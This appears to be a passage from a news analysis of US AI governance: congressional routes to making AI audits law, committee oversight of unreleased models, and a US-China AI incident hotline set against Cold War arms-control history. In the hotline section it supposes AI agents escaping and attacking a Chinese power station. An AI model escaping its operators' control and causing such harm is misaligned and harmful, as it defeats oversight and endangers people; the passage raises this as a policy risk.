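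The most promising route is a bill that the president badly wants to sign. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, both houses overrode him within days. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for this year's bill. Legislators could also copy the accord's four layers into law and challenge Trump to veto his own agreement. That would make audits compulsory but leave out the waiting period, which he has given no sign of accepting.

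From January, congressional committees can call executives to testify, subpoena documents about unreleased models, and ask METR to explain what Anthropic redacted, all without the president's signature. This would not slow any training run, but legislators would know more about the work they might want to slow.

### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI during Xi's state visit in September. The talks produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouragement for further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, because Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The two governments have not announced a shared waiting period, inspections of data centres or any limit on training.

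The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the treaty covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Neither Washington nor Beijing can yet detect from outside whether an AI model is helping to build its successor.
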